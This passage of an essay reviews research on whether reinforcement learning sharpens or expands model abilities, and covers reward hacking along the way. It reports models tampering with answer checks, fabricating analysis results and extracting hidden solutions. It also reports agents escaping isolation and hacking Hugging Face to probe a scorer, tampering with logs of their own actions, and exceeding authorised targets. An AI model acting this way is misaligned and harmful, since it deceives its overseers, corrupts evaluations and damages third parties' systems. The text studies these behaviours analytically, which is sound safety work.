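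In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a loophole closer to those in real programming work. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the files that state the problem and check the answer. Of eight instruction-trained models, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1-8B still hardly ever did.

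When Qwen2.5-7B cheated, it almost always tampered with the check, as the stronger model had sometimes done. A smaller Qwen model that had seen no examples of cheating changed the target to a number it could reach. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified whichever trick each model had available. To know whether the smaller model's trick was already present but rare, or new, we would need many thousands of samples taken from that model before training.

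Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a set of 2,000. A small Llama model ended up cheating about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it took longer to get there with a smaller share. A small Qwen model levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at around half with the larger ones. So the starting point affected where training ended up for the Qwen model but not for the Llama model, at least within the length of these runs.

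*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether hacking levels off. On a set of easy coding problems, doubling training from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rate almost unchanged. Easier problems had also reduced hacking overall, and the longer runs make it unlikely that the easier problems had only slowed hacking.

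However, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that, across 325 training runs on coding problems, some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the point where at least half of their attempts were hacks. The learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems also affected how long this took, and reordering the same problems could nearly double the time. This is compatible with Lyu's result, which compares exploits within a single run, but it shows that we can't predict hacking by treating each problem separately, since what a model learns on one problem changes what it does on others. Going from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse, which is awkward because developers often use that order to help models learn things they can't yet do.

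None of these experiments establishes a strictly new kind of exploit. On the whole they support sharpening, but they used small models and mostly simple tricks, the kind a starting model is most likely to find by accident.

### A rewarded habit or a wish for reward

A model that answers with a lone bracket could have a habit of skipping difficult tests because skipping them earned reward, without pursuing any goal. It could then keep skipping them after learning that the tests no longer count, whereas a model that seeks reward would stop.

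The reasons that models give for cheating are ambiguous evidence about whether they seek reward. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models computing tasks that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning. Across all 13 models, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification. In one case, R1-Zero made up the results of an analysis it hadn't run and explained that it was prioritising a valid submission in the time available. This sounds like someone cutting corners at work, but a model seeking reward might give the same explanation.

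Thaman's comparison also leaves some doubt about the cause. The two DeepSeek models share a base model but differ in all their later training, and neither is the base model. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, which fits either account of training.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) measured reasoning about oversight before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, models gave monitoring as their reason for complying when monitored in 2%, 11% and 26% of episodes in three environments. Afterwards, they did so in at least 92% of episodes in every run, although the training hadn't rewarded scheming. Even the lowest starting rate is about one episode in 50, so this is sharpening. It shows that reweighting alone can turn occasional thoughts about oversight into a model's usual reason for behaving well.

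Invented documents that change a model's beliefs about the grader can help to show whether the model acts out of habit or because it wants reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's o3. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish the job only by breaking the promise. A version from late in the reinforcement learning run broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9% after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

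A fixed habit of breaking promises wouldn't depend so heavily on beliefs about the grader. Without documents about the grader, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so it may already have assumed this. The increase in deference to the grader was smaller and less certain on some other coding tasks. The early version had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how the base model would behave.

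Counting explicit remarks about the grader would have missed most of this change. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions both mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Models can also take the grader into account without mentioning it.

Højmark and colleagues then compared two other models with versions of them that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The average effect of beliefs about the grader on coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to hack can therefore make a model much more responsive to the grader, but the size of the increase depends on the model.

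### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of counting cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
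|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

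When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks. Sol's cheating was therefore at least partly concentrated where honest success was probably hardest, as in the training experiments. But METR tested only the finished model, so we can't tell from the report whether reinforcement learning introduced these exploits or made existing ones more common.

The report is also only weak evidence that Sol was maximising its score. Under METR's usual method, a cheating attempt counts as a failure if METR detects it, so a model that understood this and cared about METR's verdict would have cheated less openly. Sol's behaviour looks more like a drive to get past whatever check it could see.

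METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The warning is reasonable, but it implies that both more cheating and less cheating could be worrying. METR points out that outsiders would need to examine the developer's internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment.

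### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

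OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and most of the rest were copies of Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the way their instructions required. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are like this. Within hours, the agents found another way to produce the correct answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive or tamper with it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting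 their answers.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Two-thirds mentioned gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they did much of their analysis with Sol itself, which tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about.

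#### What the agents were pursuing

The agents weren't following a reward-maximising policy for this test, because such a policy would have submitted the answers on the first day. We don't know what reward the same behaviour would have earned in training, so we can't infer much from the incident about how close the agents had come to maximising reward in training.

This behaviour is better evidence for reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense, because the agents acted on a belief about the scorer. The belief was false, and acting on it made them miss an easy success. The invented documents changed o3's behaviour in a similar way. The agents' attempts to tamper with the scoring are also relevant to Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser. But he asked for a range of settings, and this is a single test whose score isn't necessarily a reward.

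Some agents did things that an agent seeking its own reward wouldn't obviously do. They ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to give the others information. They did this partly because many thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But others shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and wrote that they were doing so for the group. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents therefore seem to have cooperated out of habit as well as pursuing passing scores.

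#### The deflationary and alarmed readings

A reader commenting on an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation has considerable support. The tasks were about breaking into software, the main model was unusually persistent, and many of the tasks couldn't be done as instructed. Persistence, hacking skill and a habit of teamwork might explain the whole episode, even if the agents had no concept of reward.

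Many agents had concluded that their task was impossible. An agent that only wanted to do the task would then have had nothing left to pursue, and could have reported the problem. These agents kept trying to obtain a pass. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This suggests that they were pursuing a pass rather than the task itself, but that could still be a learned drive to satisfy checks, without any further interest in reward.

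Cotra, who wrote the essay, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. On the alarmed reading, the agents did much of what the limit arguments imply a capable system with a badly chosen goal would do. They gathered access and tools useful for many purposes, tampered with records of their own actions, and recruited others. Most understood that they were doing something unintended, but over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. A few considered telling a human, but none did.

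The agents' ambitions appear to have been narrow. They often reasoned about evading automated checks, but rarely about evading people. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The agent coordinating much of the wider effort to cheat seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the company's systems appeared to have no connection to the test. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had reason to keep going.

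This reply makes a hidden long-term goal less likely, but a narrow goal can still cause harm. The agents compromised another company's systems for test scores. The evidence fits a learned drive to pass, guided by beliefs about the scorer, better than it fits either simple diligence or a general desire for power. Such a drive is close enough to reward-seeking to be dangerous whenever cheating looks like the only way to pass.

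### The missing comparison with the base model

Neither the report on Sol nor the one on Hugging Face measures the same behaviour in the base model, so neither can show what reinforcement learning contributed. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced it. Training records could help answer this, because OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May.

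A fair comparison would be difficult to run. A base model tested without further training would probably fail to use the tools properly, so its low rate of cheating would reflect incompetence. Researchers could instead give it a recorded transcript up to the point where an agent decided whether to join the attack, and sample the base model's decision many times. But the trained model wrote that transcript, and a good predictor of text would tend to continue the behaviour in it, so this would probably overstate the base model's inclination to join. A better comparison would start with a version fine-tuned just enough to use the tools, then test successive versions from the reinforcement learning run.

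If the early version joined the attack once in a thousand attempts, sharpening could explain the later behaviour. If it never did in a hundred thousand, expansion would be more likely. Either way, the agents' motive would still be uncertain. Researchers could test it more directly by convincing some agents that the scorer never reads transcripts and seeing whether they submit their answers and stop.

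## What each answer predicts about capabilities as reinforcement learning grows

If sharpening only delays what the limit arguments predict, the length of the delay matters a lot. A delay of three years would leave little time to prepare. If it lasted sixty, it would be hard to tell whether the arguments were simply wrong. The length depends partly on how quickly developers can increase reinforcement learning, but more on whether training can reward part of a behaviour before the model ever produces the whole.

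### How fast reinforcement learning can grow

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute (the total amount of calculation) for pretraining as for all later training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI. Reasoning models changed this ratio. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one AI chip) for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1, its first reasoning model, and o3.

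Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that began at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the pace to last little more than another year, because once reinforcement learning takes up much of the budget, it can't grow faster than the budget does. At least one company, the AI programming tool maker Cursor, seems to have reached that point. Cursor said it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model, according to a vendor's blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

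From then on, growth depends mostly on the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. A single company can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over all the rest would multiply its compute by seven to ten, and it could do this only once. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI calls a tenfold increase every year unrealistic and a fivefold increase ambitious.

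### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study what additional reinforcement learning achieves. In most of their experiments, they trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. For a fixed base model and fixed training problems, the success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

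$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value they measured for their best recipe, the success rate has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. A further tenfold increase in compute would add less than 1% of the total gain. In their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve they fitted to the first half closely predicted the second.

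Larger models, longer answers and larger batches all raised the performance ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to average the training signal over long and short answers, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

When Khatri and colleagues calculated the network's final layer with higher numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%, with the same base model and the same problems. The 52% ceiling had therefore come from a flaw in the training rather than the limit of what the base model could already do. But once they had combined all their best choices, undoing any one of them hardly moved the ceiling. We would expect this if a good recipe runs into a limit set by the base model and the problems, though the recipes could also share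 some flaw that nobody has found yet.

Developers may not be able to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is coming. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the S-shaped curve and a log-linear curve, which rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over those steps. By step 350, the model trained only on mathematics had stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the one also trained on programming had levelled off. The researchers also show that both curves can arise when a model only shifts between strategies it already has, so steady gains are not a sign of expansion.

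### Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning has improved models very inefficiently. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more compute per answer raised the model's score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half as large, so matching the first would take about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Ord says that such increases were possible only because developers started from so little, and that they will soon be impractical. Most further gains from reasoning models would then have to come from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

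Part of the difference may arise because answers get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone would make the line half as steep.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure rests on thin data, because OpenAI's charts have only a few points and no numbers on the compute axes. Better methods can also make the line steeper. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a standard one, although with much less compute than OpenAI used. The cost of reaching a given score also falls over time. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath,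 a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million for the same score, at what Epoch AI estimates was about a third of the cost. However, the essay agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers.

The reply gives good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but less reason to expect reinforcement learning to stay efficient. Khatri's curve implies a worse outlook than Ord's line in one respect, because returns eventually disappear if the base model and problems stay fixed.

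Slow progress of this kind mostly delays what the limit arguments predict. It could also undermine the optimal-policy argument in practice, if approaching the optimum costs more than anyone can ever spend. But Ord's evidence is about skill at hard problems, and exploiting a scorer can take much less training to learn than solving the problem. In the experiment on loopholes in a language-model judge, exploits took hold after a few hundred rewards. Slower growth in skill could even increase the relative advantage of cheating, because it would leave more problems that a model can't solve honestly.

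### How long a rare behaviour could take to appear

The following calculation is an illustration with invented probabilities. Suppose that training finds new behaviour only by blind sampling. The model's chance of success stays fixed until it succeeds, and nothing short of complete success earns a reward. A behaviour with a base probability of 10^-6 then turns up about once in a million attempts, and one with a base probability of 10^-12 takes a million times as many. If developers put all their growth in compute into making more attempts, the extra wait depends on the growth rate:

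| Yearly growth in attempts | Time to reach 10,000 times as many | Time to reach a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4 years | 6 years |
| 4-fold | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 2.5-fold | 10 years | 15 years |

The fourfold row may be the most realistic for the next few years. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power. The count starts from Khatri's longest run, which made at least 15 million attempts and so could have come across a behaviour that occurs about once in ten million attempts.

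Now suppose the behaviour with a base probability of 10^-12 consists of twelve steps, each of which the model gets right one time in ten. Rewarding each correct step, as in the earlier example of process rewards, cuts the search from about a trillion attempts to about 120, or ten per step. A single reward at the halfway point would cut it to about two million, or one million for each half.

So the delay depends much more on whether training can reward success in stages than on how fast compute grows. In this example, increasing compute tenfold a year instead of 2.5-fold shortens the wait by nine years, while rewarding each step removes almost all of it. Without intermediate rewards, a plan with a base probability of 10^-100 would stay out of reach for about ninety years even at tenfold growth.

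But training each step separately isn't always enough. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts at each problem. Qu then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only completely correct sequences.

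Two of the models learned nothing. The third, a Gemma model, reached an average success rate of 48%. Before this training, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six once, complete successes occurred about once in 20,000 attempts, and that was enough for training to improve the model. For the other two models, 100 worked examples of mixed sequences raised the success rate to about 5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 31% and 45%.

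These results are less favourable to expansion than those of Wang and colleagues, whose models practised single operations and then combined them without help. Both experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so it's unclear which result is more typical. If Qu's is, a model could learn every part of a plan to overpower its developers from ordinary tasks and still never combine them unless training also rewarded some combinations. Developers who train agents on longer and longer projects will probably reward many useful combinations, some of which could also help an agent gain power.

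### What sharpening and expansion predict

If reinforcement learning only sharpens, a model's success rate should rise toward the share of problems that the base model can solve in a practical number of attempts, and then stop. Better pretraining should raise that limit. If reinforcement learning expands what a model can do, the success rate should rise past that limit.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to test the role of pretraining. They pretrained models on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. The better a model had learned to predict human moves, the higher it scored after a given amount of reinforcement learning. This correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A language model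 with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

Sharpening predicts that results will depend strongly on pretraining, but reinforcement learning that expanded capabilities would also benefit from a better starting point. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is more informative. For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning barely changed this chance, and more pretraining often raised it further. On hard puzzles, training promoted some correct moves that the model had seldom chosen. But Shen and colleagues counted any move with a probability below 5% as rare, and a move that appears once in a hundred attempts is easy to find by sampling. Training also strengthened some wrong moves on the same kinds of puzzle.

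Results from a larger model seem to support expansion more. Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model improved steadily during reinforcement learning, whether it had one attempt or 16 at each problem. However, Meta measured this on the training problems, and 16 attempts are too few to show what the starting model could do. Cheng and colleagues prove that even an improvement at 1,024 attempts can come from reweighting, if training makes a rare but valid strategy common enough to appear.

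The chess experiments also suggest that developers will keep expanding reinforcement learning even if it only sharpens existing abilities, making them reliable. As the total budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. If the same holds for much larger models, reinforcement learning will take up more of their budgets, and that growth will properly test the dilution argument.

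### Recent results at the frontier

Scores on the hardest tests have risen quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems, each of which can take an expert weeks. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Latent Space, a technology newsletter, reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. The last two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in the meantime.

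The earlier records look a lot like sharpening. Earlier models had already solved 11 of the 15 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. Astra's score is harder to explain this way, because all models together had solved only 17 of the 48 problems by the time of GPT-5.2 Pro's run. Those models hadn't made thousands of attempts at each problem, so they might have solved more with enough tries. Still, a rise from 35% to nearly 98% would be surprising if models had only become more reliable at using old abilities.

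But other things did change. Latent Space calls Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate" model, after the company's new data centres, and describes it as "lightly looped". A looped network usually runs some of its layers more than once for each token, so it does more calculation before writing each one. If Astra's base model can solve problems that earlier base models couldn't, reinforcement learning might only have sharpened what that base model could already do.

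A test of Astra without written reasoning supports this possibility. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, when it has to answer immediately, can do tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier median forecast, using data up to April 2026, was that this figure could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Longer answers therefore can't account for all of Astra's improvement. Epoch AI had already noted that models were improving rapidly without written reasoning, and doubted that reinforcement learning was the cause.

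The way a test is run can also change a model's score substantially, without any further training. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar environments whose rules it has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

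Time horizons don't settle the matter either, because METR's test has too few long tasks to show whether progress is approaching a ceiling. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating made the later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain.

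The cleanest evidence would come from successive models with the same base. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from GPT-4o's base model, so that 18 months of progress came from later training rather than a better base. Epoch AI goes further and says that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that no amount of compute per answer would have achieved before. This seems likely for long tasks that involve tools, but confirming it would take thousands of attempts by the shared base model, which outside researchers can't use.

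### From capability to maximisation

If future models scored nearly 100% on every test, this would support the optimal-policy argument for tasks like those in the tests. A model that gets nearly full marks behaves almost as a reward-maximising policy would, whether its ability came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Astra's results so far support the argument only in some areas. Epoch AI ranks Astra first in mathematics, but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

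High scores would lend much less support to the reward-seeker argument, because models with different motives can get the same score. They would make some of Cohen's assumptions more plausible, such as that an advanced agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, but they would not be direct evidence that the agent cares about reward.

Greater capability doesn't always come with more of the behaviour people fear, either. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it is only one test, and OpenAI designed and ran it. An honest model would stay within its limits, but so would a reward-seeker that expected the grader to penalise going beyond them.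 To tell which Astra resembles, researchers could repeat the test after changing what Astra believes the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.
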